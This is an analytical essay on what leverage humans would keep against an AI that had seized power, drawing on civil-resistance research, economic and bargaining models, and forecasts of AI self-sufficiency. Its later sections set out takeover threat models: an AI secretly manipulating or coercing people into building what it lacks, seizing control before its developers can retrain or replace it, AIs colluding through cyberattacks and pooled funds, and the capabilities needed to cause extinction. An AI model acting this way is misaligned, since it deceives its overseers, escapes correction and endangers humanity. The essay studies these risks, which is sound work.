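Sharp argued mainly from historical examples. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which aimed to change a regime, expel a foreign occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

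"Why Civil Resistance Works" gives two main reasons that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. They attract more people, and a government that attacks unarmed crowds tends to turn its own supporters and foreign countries against it. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully as violent ones. Large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success.

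Stephan and Chenoweth expected soldiers to defect more readily to unarmed movements, but they found no significant effect. Soldiers defected in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half of those campaigns succeeded without military defections. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and officials may change sides even when the army doesn't, as happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

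Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019. Among 565 finished campaigns, 51 percent of the nonviolent ones and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded, much the same split as in the earlier count. But since 2010, fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 percent of violent ones have succeeded.

Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s, but has involved only 1.3 percent since 2010. Organisers now rely heavily on marches, which disrupt a country less than strikes do, and on social media, where governments can watch them.

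The data leave out movements that governments crushed before anyone wrote about them, and Stephan and Chenoweth concede that this may bias their results towards success. Of every 100 nonviolent campaigns on the list, 51 succeeded. If governments had crushed another 100 that went unrecorded, the true success rate would be about 25 percent, no better than the recorded rate for violent campaigns, though some failed violent movements must be missing too.

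In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), Alexei Anisin added omitted campaigns and others from the nineteenth century, and got a nonviolent success rate of 48 percent, only a little lower than the original figure. He also objects to how researchers classify partly violent campaigns. A reply, *Learning from Criticisms of Civil Resistance*, agrees that the comparison neglects several factors but argues that his picture of science is idealised. People may also choose peaceful methods where they already expect to win, in which case the methods explain less of their success.

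The record is still decent evidence that unarmed people have often beaten armed governments, but all of those governments were made up of people.

### What would carry over to a machine

Serbia's security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators in 2000. An AI that ruled through human police could face the same kind of refusal, but one whose police were loyal AI systems could not.

Outrage would also put less pressure on an AI than on a human ruler. In South Africa, many white business owners came to support the anti-apartheid movement after waves of strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions. An AI that ruled the whole world would have no foreign trading partners to lose. Stephan and Chenoweth note that a movement may have less leverage when it differs from its opponent in language, religion or culture, an effect they call "social distance". The distance between people and an AI would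 be greater than any between two human groups. A massacre might still horrify the AI's human collaborators, and their feelings would matter for as long as the AI needed their help.

Refusing to work is the form of human resistance that carries over best to an AI ruler, because it doesn't depend on the ruler's sympathy. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, and the government closed all but three checkpoints. An AI might not care about empty hospital wards, but it would care if nobody staffed the control room of a power station that supplied its data centres. Far fewer people would therefore have leverage than in a human dictatorship. Teachers and shopkeepers could help mainly by feeding and hiding the technicians who refused to work.

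### A ruler that prefers tax to theft

An AI with no conscience and no disloyal soldiers might still have selfish reasons to treat people tolerably. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants to make as many paperclips as possible, an example he takes from Bostrom. People own the zinc it needs. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

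At first, people have a government that can punish theft, for example by fining the AI, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI would gain most by stealing without being punished and least by stealing and being punished, so it will buy the zinc if it believes the threat. The threat is credible only if people would be better off punishing a theft than tolerating it. A takeover ends this protection because people no longer control the electricity or the courts.

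Thompson next considers an AI that is too strong for people to punish but has equally strong rivals. Each AI can rob the people in its own territory but not the other AIs. If the local AI takes everything, people permanently move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI avoids this by skimming, or taking a smaller share so that people stay. This no longer protects people if the AIs collude or people can't move.

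Thompson then supposes that a single AI rules everywhere. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a bandit who settles down and robs the same people every year does better by leaving them something to work with, because he has an "encompassing interest" in their output. Similarly, Thompson's AI can take everything now, which gives people little reason to produce much afterward, or it can tax them every year and leave them enough to keep producing.

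Its choice depends on how much it values the future. Let δ, its *discount factor*, be the value today of one unit received a year from now. With δ = 0.9, next year's unit is worth 0.9, the one after that 0.81, and so on. If S is what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, s the smaller amount it can take in each later year, and T the yearly tax, then

- taxing for ever is worth T / (1 − δ);
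- stealing is worth S + δs / (1 − δ);
- the AI taxes if δ is at least (S − T) / (S − s).

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because backups would free it from a natural lifespan. It might even commit to a fixed tax rate or fair procedures before taking anything, if that encouraged people to produce more. People would not have won these terms by resisting, even if they looked like lasting concessions, because people make no choices in this version of the model.

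The terms could also be very harsh. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, health care and education if these increased output. By that logic, a ruler has no reason to provide for anyone who will never produce more than they consume.

### Payment in advance

Refusing to work is part of Thompson's hardest case, in which a very strong AI has only one chance to take people's goods and no stake in what happens to them later. This could happen if many AIs had insecure claims to the same zinc. Thompson adapts the case from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

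People first decide how much to produce, and the AI steals any surplus. If they produce only what they need to live on, the AI has almost nothing to steal, so it must either leave them alone or pay them in advance for zinc they haven't made yet. They have a reason to deliver the zinc, because the AI will take what little they own if they cheat.

The AI has to wait for delivery, so it pays in advance only if it is patient enough. Suppose the zinc would be worth 60 to it on delivery, and ignoring people and using its time elsewhere would be worth 30. It will pay as long as the delay reduces the zinc's value to it by no more than half. Otherwise it ignores people, and they survive in poverty.

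Unlike most strikes, this kind needs hardly any organisation. Each producer will lose any surplus they pile up, so each has a private reason not to produce one. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

However, the argument has a large gap, because it assumes the AI can trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but can't threaten to kill them unless they work. Colossus governs almost entirely by such threats. City residents also can't easily fall back on subsistence, because their food and water depend on the same electricity and transport that the ruler uses.

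### Adding robots to the example

After a completed takeover by a single AI, people can neither punish the ruler nor leave, so in Thompson's account their protection depends entirely on its patience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking everything yields 100 once and nothing afterwards, while taxing yields 48 a year for ever. The AI will tax if its discount factor, the value it places on next year's income relative to this year's, is at least (100 − 48) / 100, or 0.52. At 0.9, taxation is worth 48 / 0.1 = 480, so the AI taxes. At 0.4, taxation is worth only 80, so the AI takes everything.

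If the ruler can also replace people with robots that yield 70 a year using the land, energy and materials that people used before, this option is worth 700 at a discount factor of 0.9. The ruler therefore replaces its subjects even though it is very patient. Robots would cost something to build, so the last row of the table includes an initial cost of 200, net of anything the ruler seizes from people.

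| Ruler's choice | Value at δ = 0.4 | Value at δ = 0.8 | Value at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take everything once | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tax people for ever | 80 | 240 | 480 |
| Replace people, robots free | 117 | 350 | 700 |
| Replace people, robots cost 200 | −83 | 150 | 500 |

If the robots cost 200, the ruler keeps people as taxpayers only if its discount factor is between 0.52 and about 0.89. A less patient ruler robs them, and a more patient one replaces them with robots. Patience gives an AI less reason to steal from people, but it also makes the AI more willing to pay now for robots that will be useful for centuries.

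A ruler may also be less patient when it is less secure. If it expects a 50 percent chance of losing power each year, it should value next year's tax at no more than half of this year's. That is just below the 0.52 it needs to prefer taxing, so it would take everything now. A resistance that frightened the ruler but couldn't remove it could therefore make life worse for everybody.

Thompson's model doesn't include the replacement of human workers. He justifies this in a footnote with *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. An AI might make zinc more efficiently than people do, but gain even more by using its computing power to design spacecraft. It would then be better off leaving the zinc to people.

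This works only while the AI's own labour is scarce. An AI that can copy itself and build robots doesn't have to choose between zinc and spacecraft, as a busy engineer would. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes how human-level AIs could multiply much faster than factories, roads and equipment, so that each extra worker would add less and less to output and wages would crash.

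People might still have a comparative advantage in something, but what they produced could be worth less than the resources that kept them alive. If a worker produced 5 units of value a year and used land and energy worth 8 to the ruler, the ruler would gain 3 by doing without that worker. The 70 in the example applies only if the robots need the resources people are using. If the robots could work in an uninhabited desert, the ruler could have both their output and the tax.

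In his conclusion, Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI. He expects it to be indifferent to people and to have little reason to steal from them, though it might harm them as a by-product, for example through pollution. People might then pay it to pollute less, but it is hard to see what they would pay with if it needs no human inputs. His three conditions therefore need a fourth, that the ruler can replace people for less than their work is worth to it.

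### What the machines need from people

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) sets a demanding test for when an AI ruler would no longer need people. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human dropped dead.

Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house their chips. To expand, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print circuits on them with lithography machines, and build more data centres and power stations. In the longer term, they would need to find new materials when the old ones ran out and protect themselves against events such as geomagnetic storms.

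People are essential to all of this today. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, estimates that removing them would cut output by 100 percent in every major sector. Tractors and harvesters make farmers vastly more productive, but without farmers the machines would sit idle.

A strike wouldn't affect every part of this chain at the same speed. Gas-fired power stations need a constant supply of fuel, so a refusal by pipeline workers could hurt within days. Chips keep working for years after the factory that made them has closed. If 5 percent of a ruler's chips failed each year (an invented rate) and nobody replaced them, about 60 percent would still work after ten years (0.95^10). The workers who keep the electricity flowing therefore have the most immediate leverage, but a ruler with plenty of chips and a few solar farms could probably outlast strikers, who would need food in the meantime.

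Chip workers' strength is instead that they are hard to replace. In Cotra and Lee's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

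Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it's profitable. She also expects more capable AIs to use textbooks and trial and error to work out what they don't know, doing each job badly at first. A superintelligence would presumably be good at learning this way, but it would still have to wait for each test batch of chips.

### How many people, and which ones

Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Nobody has done a proper count, and she would like to see one. Fifty million would be about 1 percent of the world's 5 billion working-age people.

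Because that share is so small, a strike's chances depend heavily on how long the work takes to learn. If the ruler could train anyone to do it, one cooperating adult in a hundred would be enough, so more than 99 percent of adults would have to refuse. If the work takes years to learn, a strike by the people who already know how to do it could succeed even if everyone else obeyed.

An AI could reduce the need for skilled workers long before it had good robots. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this might become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it, but a ruler with weapons might be able to force them. If an electrician refused to work, a frightened, untrained neighbour could be doing the job the next morning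 by following the AI's instructions.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how few workers a ruling superintelligence would need. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to handle the awkward remaining tasks. Lee thinks this is far too low because those tasks are scattered across the world. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables, and deal with a stuck machine at a mine in Chile.

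If Cotra is right, the ruler would find it very hard to do without any of the last few thousand workers, but it could guard them, pay them lavishly or hold their families hostage. With 5 billion people to choose from, it could fill 1,000 jobs even if only one person in five million was willing.

### What robots can do in 2026

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, RAND, 2025) counts millions of robots already in use, including driverless cars, drones and machines in homes and businesses, and warns that an AI able to hack them could take over many at once. But a hijacked delivery drone would be far more useful for attacking a substation than for repairing one.

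Repair work needs something closer to a human body. Cotra estimates current production of humanoid robots at thousands or tens of thousands, and she and Lee agree that the robots aren't very useful yet. She suspects the main problem is their control software, which AI research is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Robots can dance, but picking something up without crushing it is much harder, because a hand needs many touch sensors and very fine control of force. Robots also use too much energy and break down too often, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

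The number of working robots depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year. After ten years they will have made about 10 million, and after fourteen years more than 160 million. If each robot wears out after a year, only about 5 million will be working at the end of the tenth year. If each lasts a week, only about 100,000 will be working, and many of those would be repairing the others.

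Lee's pessimism comes partly from reporting on simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, whose four-mile-an-hour delivery robots worked well, and predicted that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He thinks a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable machines.

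The two forecasts for full self-sufficiency are far apart, and both are informed guesses about an industry that barely exists. Cotra thinks it could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10 percent chance in the next 20 and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

An AI that had already taken control, which neither forecast quite assumes, could order every car factory to build robots, ignore safety rules and accept losses that would bankrupt a company. All of this should bring the date forward. Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that a superintelligence could avoid ordinary robots by directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but he thinks a new kind of technology might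 take decades to develop.

A ruler that still depends on people would also need human workers to build the first few million robots that replace them. A strike in the robot factories could therefore prolong its dependence on everyone else, but a strike in the power stations after those robots were built would come too late.

The loss of leverage would probably be gradual. Planned Obsolescence marks three stages:

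- *Adequacy*: the machines can just about produce something without people. A total strike would cripple the ruler's industry but no longer stop it.
- *Parity*: losing the AIs would slow production more than losing the people would. A strike would still hurt, but people would now be the less important half of the workforce.
- *Supremacy*: production would rise if the people left. The ruler would be glad to see them strike.

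### Waiting until nobody can strike

Some writers think a ruler would keep people anyway. Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, argues that AI would have little reason to compete for the Earth's surface, since machines work best in a cold vacuum, away from water. People already voluntarily work late into the night to build data centres, power stations and chip factories for it. He thinks a superintelligence would be foolish to destroy such cheap and enthusiastic servants.

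This is a good argument about the present, but it depends on people remaining useful. Stock goes on to describe how an AI that had tired of people could stop needing them. It would cooperate for a hundred years while people built robots to run the factories, trained them to do every human job and put generators everywhere. Then it would switch itself off without warning, leaving in the dark a population that relied on it for almost everything.

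The ruler may need people for less than a century. Cotra points out that AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what the AIs lacked, perhaps in secret. Companies would be making many of the same investments for their own reasons, so people might notice little. Workers wouldn't know there was a ruler to strike against, and by the time it revealed itself, it might no longer need their labor.

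Waiting is also risky for the AI. Its developers could discover its plans, retrain it or replace it with a newer system, and another AI could take over first. To avoid these risks, an AI might seize control while it still needed millions of workers. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over and keep robust control while they still depended on human labor. People would then know who ruled them, and for some years they could do the AI some harm by refusing to work.

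Even during those years, people would be growing more dependent on the machines. Vermeer and colleagues warn that once robots do most of the repair work, there may be too few trained people left to restore essential services after an attack. A strike that brought down the ruler would leave the survivors with the same problem.

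## Bargaining, threats and rival AIs

Once robots can do everyone's job, people can't hurt the ruler by refusing to work. Fighting them might still take a lot of resources, though, so even a ruler that was sure to win might give them something to avoid a fight. Political scientists have a simple model for working out how much it would give.

### What avoiding a fight is worth

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever go to war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would have produced.

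In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning applies to an AI and humanity. Let everything in dispute be worth 1. If the AI would win with probability p, and fighting would cost it c, then fighting is worth p − c to it. It will accept any settlement that gives it at least that much, so the most people can hold out for is

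1 − (p − c) = 1 − p + c.

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of fighting to the AI, as a share of the stakes | Most that people can hold out for |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 70% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 99% | 2% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows the most that people could get, and they could end up with much less. At 99 percent, fighting offers them a 1 percent chance of winning and enormous losses, so they would be better off accepting almost any terms they could survive. Both sides would do better under any division that leaves people between nothing and 3 percent than they would in a war, and the model doesn't determine which division they will reach. A ruler that made one offer and refused to negotiate could keep nearly everything. People's threat to fight is most believable when the offer is so bad that they have nothing to lose.

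Three percent could still be enough to live on if the total is large. Suppose the stakes are worth $100 trillion and fighting would cost the AI $2 trillion. Eight billion people could then get at most $3 trillion, or $375 each. If the AI's industries later made the stakes a hundred times larger and fighting still cost $2 trillion, people's maximum share would fall to 1.02 percent, but it would be worth $102 trillion, which is more than the entire original stakes.

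Nearly all of that $102 trillion comes from the remaining 1 percent chance that people would win. If that chance disappears, the most they can bargain for is $2 trillion, which is what fighting them would cost the ruler, however rich the ruler becomes.

The result also depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Fearon assumes that neither side prefers an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share of the same average size, and a side that dislikes gambling will concede more. For example, if the AI valued a share x at √x, so that each additional gain mattered less to it, it would settle for 0.97², or 94 percent, and leave people up to 6 percent. An AI that only wanted as many paperclips as possible would value each one equally and concede no more than 3 percent.

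### Why a deal might fail

Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why people sometimes fail to reach these deals and go to war instead. Each side may have private information about its strength and a reason to lie about it, or one side may be unable to make a promise that the other can believe. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), argues that both problems would be unusually severe between people and AIs, and that the two sides might also lack the customs that keep human wars limited.

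Goldstein is mainly writing about AIs with roughly human-level power, although he says his analysis could also cover a single superintelligence. He excludes AIs that are dramatically stronger than people, because models of strategic conflict don't apply to such unequal sides, such as a person stepping on an anthill. As the gap widens, the stronger side has less to lose from fighting and so less reason to bargain. His argument therefore applies better before or during a takeover than after one, though parts of it still hold when the capability gap is large.

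Disagreement about who would win is enough to prevent a deal. If both people in the $100 example are certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. Goldstein expects such disagreement because nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war between people and AIs to learn from. He also thinks people may be overconfident, since many doubt that an AI could ever be a real opponent.

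A completed takeover should remove much of that overconfidence, but even a moderate error could be fatal. If people thought a revolt had a 20 percent chance of success and would lose them 5 percent of the stakes whether or not it succeeded, they would refuse any offer below 15 percent. A ruler that knew their real chance was 1 percent would offer at most 3 percent.

The ruler could also misjudge people, who might have hidden weapons or more supporters than it knows about. To win concessions, they would have to convince it that these weapons or supporters exist, but good evidence would help the ruler find them. Without evidence, the ruler has reason to ignore their claims, because a movement that was bluffing would make the same ones. Secrecy therefore helps people prepare a revolt but makes it harder to bargain by threatening one.

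### Deals that power outgrows

Promises are hard to believe when one side is rapidly gaining strength. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining fail in several kinds of dispute. Goldstein expects such shifts from AI because more computing power makes models more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may help build better AIs.

Suppose that this year's resources are worth 100 and everything after that is worth 1,000. The AI has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today and will have a 99 percent chance next year. War costs each side 10, and the winner takes everything from then on. If people fight today, they can expect

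0.4 × 1,100 − 10 = 430.

If people wait, the AI might give them all 100 of this year's resources. Next year, however, they could demand at most 20, which is 1 percent of that year's 1,000 plus the AI's cost of 10. Waiting is therefore worth at most 120, and people should fight now even if the AI offers them everything it has today.

This war is worth 0.6 × 1,100 − 10 = 650 to the AI, which would like to prevent it. Both sides would do better if they could agree on 440 for people and 660 for the AI. But people know that to deliver 440, the AI would have to give up far more next year than they could then force it to.

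After a takeover, most of this shift has already happened. But a ruler that still depends on its workers may be becoming self-sufficient, in which case, by the same arithmetic, the workers do better to strike early. The ruler's best response is to treat them generously until it no longer needs them.

Compromise is difficult when even a partial concession shifts power. Goldstein gives the examples of an off switch and limits on an AI's right to improve itself. After a takeover, people could more easily win food, land or medicine than weapons or a veto, but they would need weapons or a veto to make the ruler keep supplying the food.

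### Limits on war

Even countries at war often limit how they fight. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with *focal points*, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a river or the first use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war.

| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
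|---|---|---|
| Your payoff from limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Your payoff from total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each side does best to fight a limited war if it expects the other to do the same, and a total war if it expects a total war. A focal point helps by giving both sides the same expectation. Schelling thought that such limits usually need some symmetry, so that each side can answer a violation in kind. But an AI may have no cities, civilians or prisoners for people to spare. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal to publish a "price list" for attacks. In an AI version, each human city could correspond to a particular group of computers.

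Once the gap in power is large, agreeing on limits to a conflict no longer solves the problem. If the ruling AI can wipe out its opponents so easily that total war is worth 0.5 to it whatever they do, it has no reason to fight a limited war. People could announce a penalty for each kind of attack, but they would have no way to impose it.

### Threatening what the ruler wants

In the bargaining model, people can get better terms by making it more damaging for the ruler to fight them. Suppose they could wreck 30 percent of what the ruler wants, perhaps by destroying chip factories and power stations. If the ruler were certain they would do it, the most they could get would rise from 3 percent to 33 percent. If it thought there was only a 10 percent chance they would do it, its expected loss from this would be 3 percent, and the most they could get would be 6 percent.

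Small countries have used threats successfully against stronger ones. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon points out that North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares ordinary war to a wrestling match, which is decided by strength and skill, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome, and people fighting for survival would care a great deal.

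He also argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to help a country eliminate another's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, because thousands of steps would have to go right without a chance to test them together first. Hiding weapons would make this harder. If people hid 20 bombs and the attacker had a 98 percent chance of finding each one, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one survived (1 − 0.98^20).

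Fearon's chapter is about countries that use AI against each other, and he says he has no considered view on AIs that act for themselves. He suggests isolating weapons from computer networks to keep an AI out, but he isn't sure what anyone could do if it brainwashed or blackmailed the commanders instead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think he discounts superintelligence too readily. They point out that people had trouble imagining viruses before modern medicine, but biological warfare still turned out to be a real danger.

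Writers disagree about whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has claimed that superintelligent AIs could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The Institute for Law & AI is unsure. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence may produce a "wonder weapon" able to disable an enemy's command systems. A superintelligence that already controlled the arsenals wouldn't need either invention, except against weapons people had hidden.

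A threat against the ruler must also endanger something it values. North Korea is safe because it can threaten American cities, which Americans care about. A misaligned ruler might care about a human city only for its workers or its power station, so people would have to threaten the machines themselves. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A secret movement without an air force or missiles would find this even harder, although some of its members might already work at the target sites.

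Even if people could carry out the threat, the ruler would have to believe they would. Destroying the power stations would also cut off their own water and food, so they would have good reason to back down if the ruler refused to give in. An automatic device could solve this problem. Saboteurs might wire a chip factory to explode unless somebody entered a code every day, so that arresting them would set it off. Colossus had no off switch for much the same reason, to prevent people from backing down.

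The device would deter the ruler only if the ruler knew about it, and revealing it would prompt a search. The ruler could then torture the people who knew the code or build a second factory somewhere else. A ruler with time to prepare can also keep spare equipment, spread its machines out and move human workers away from anything irreplaceable. If it had spares for two-thirds of what people could wreck, the 30 percent loss would fall to 10 percent. It could also respond with its own threat, as Colossus did when it held cities hostage.

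These threats are therefore strongest in the first months or years, while the ruler still relies on a few factories that people can reach. Installing the devices before the takeover would make the threats stronger, but few governments would allow explosives in their power stations.

### Why a ruler might keep its word

Suppose people win 3 percent. A few years later, the ruler's chance of winning a war has risen to 99.9 percent and the war's cost to the ruler has fallen to 0.1 percent. People could now hold out for at most 0.2 percent, so a ruler that considered only its material interest would take back the rest. Fearon calls the absence of any authority that can police agreements *anarchy*. People living under an AI would be in a similar position even though they had a government, because that government would be the party they needed protection from.

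The ruler might still have reasons to keep its word. It could need people's trust later, or want a good reputation with another AI. Keeping the promise might also require few of its resources. A ruler that had moved most of its industry into space might not bother to reclaim a few farming regions, especially if it placed even a slight value on people or on honesty. Even a misaligned AI could have some goals that favour people.

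AIs might also be able to bind themselves in ways people can't. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might enable countries to make binding commitments. A ruling AI could, in principle, rewrite its own goals to include keeping an agreement, or hand over a region to a separate AI built to defend the people there. Its subjects would have to check that it had done so. Goldstein points out that even an AI's developers have little insight into how it will pursue its goals. The subjects would be inspecting a system much more capable than they are, probably with tools it had supplied.

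Indifference is a weak protection because a ruler can need more land at any time, and people who are easier to ignore are usually easier to rob. If taking back a farming region would gain the ruler 5 units of resources and suppressing the farmers would use up 10, it will leave them alone. Once better robots reduce the 10 to 1, only the ruler's values or its reputation still protect them.

People also have trouble making believable promises, because eight billion people can't guarantee that no group among them, now or later, will try to overthrow the ruler or build a rival to it. *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (Totschnig, 2023) argues that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI would come to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. If free people had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of building a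 successful rival, they would have about a 39 percent chance of doing so within 500 years (1 − 0.999^500). A patient ruler might not accept that risk. It could reduce the risk by killing people, or by watching them closely and keeping them away from advanced computers, so a settlement that let them live might still leave them very little freedom.

### Playing one AI against another

A single ruler has no competitors, but if several AIs divided control, people could offer their help to whichever gave the best terms, just as the producers in Thompson's model could move to a less greedy ruler.

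People would be most valuable to AIs that were closely matched. Suppose two AIs are equally likely to win a war, and people can raise either side's chance from 50 to 52 percent by joining it. The other side's chance falls to 48 percent, so having people as allies instead of enemies is worth 4 percent of the stakes to each AI. That is more than people could get from a single ruler with a 99 percent chance of beating them. Even if the two AIs never fought, the one with human support could demand a larger share in negotiations.

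An AI might also need human partners to catch up with a stronger rival. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its code to foreign governments with little to lose, along with a promise to help them dominate the world. Those governments would have computers, territory and perhaps an army to bargain with, at least until the AI could take these for itself.

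The AIs could have trouble trusting one another for the same reasons that people would have trouble trusting them. Each would be improving quickly and might expect today's agreement to be worthless in a month. Goldstein suggests building AIs with widely different architectures, because systems that think in different ways may find it harder to act together. He borrows Schelling's example of a mob of 20 that fails to overpower a man with six bullets because its members can't coordinate. To use such divisions, people would need a way to approach one AI without the others finding out, and it would help to have a good idea of what that AI wanted.

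The same model supports the case that the AIs would settle among themselves. If each of the two equal AIs would lose 10 percent of the stakes in a war, fighting is worth 40 percent to each and an even split is worth 50 percent. Each therefore gains 10 percentage points by making peace, more than the 4 it would gain from human support. They could also agree to divide whatever people still owned and not to bid for human help, much as employers sometimes agree not to compete for workers.

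Two AIs might trust such an agreement more than one with people. They could inspect copies of each other's programs, or jointly build a successor that pursued both their goals in agreed proportions. The fictional AIs Colossus and Guardian merged soon after they met, but real AIs would first have to learn how to read goals from a program and how to give a successor the right ones.

Goldstein describes how AIs could build up a government in steps without merging, starting with small joint actions such as strikes against the companies that employ them. The AIs could vote online, pool their money in digital currencies, and punish uncooperative AIs with cyberattacks. Later they might collect taxes and pay for a common police force. People would then be dealing with one organisation again, which would have little reason to give them a vote.

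Which outcome is more likely depends mainly on how different the AIs are and how long they stay evenly matched. Copies of one model share the same goals, so people would have little to offer any of them. People would have a better chance with AIs from competing companies or countries, which would have different goals and secret abilities. Even then, people's help would be worth almost nothing if it changed an AI's chance of victory by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If the AIs fought, people would still be living on the battlefield.

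Helping the winner doesn't guarantee freedom either. The Tlaxcalans supplied many of the warriors who helped Cortés defeat the Aztecs. They won some self-government and other privileges from the Spanish crown, and kept some of these for generations, but they too became Spanish subjects. An AI built only to hunt another AI might switch itself off afterwards, but one with goals of its own would no longer have a rival to give it a reason to bargain for human help.

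## Surviving out of reach and fighting as guerrillas

People with nothing to offer an AI ruler might survive in places it doesn't bother to go. Some of the world's eight billion people live in deserts, on Arctic coasts, and on islands that ships visit twice a year, and no disaster in recorded history has come close to killing everyone. Staying alive is the least that counts as meaningful resistance, and only if the survivors are free enough to try something later.

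### How hard it would be to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a RAND report, examines whether an AI could wipe out humanity, setting aside whether it would want to. Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. A collapse that left a few thousand people alive didn't count as extinction.

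They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild the population. Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist has made the same point about existing arsenals but added, according to The Debrief, that a determined country could apparently build an arsenal large enough to cause extinction. An AI that controlled the world's factories could do the same.

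Vermeer's team couldn't rule out extinction from engineered diseases, but couldn't determine whether it was likely. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities would also isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so the AI would have to reach each of them some other way.

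The third scenario was deliberately overheating the planet with gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis. They were less sure what an AI would contribute to it, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and wouldn't happen by accident, but is possible.

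The team also concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of four capabilities. A completed takeover would supply some of them.

| What the AI would need | Position after a takeover |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Depends on the ruler's goals |
| Control of the physical systems involved | The ruler already has it, or can order people to provide it |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions | Much less necessary, since few people could stop it |
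| The ability to keep running without people | Only a self-sufficient ruler has it |

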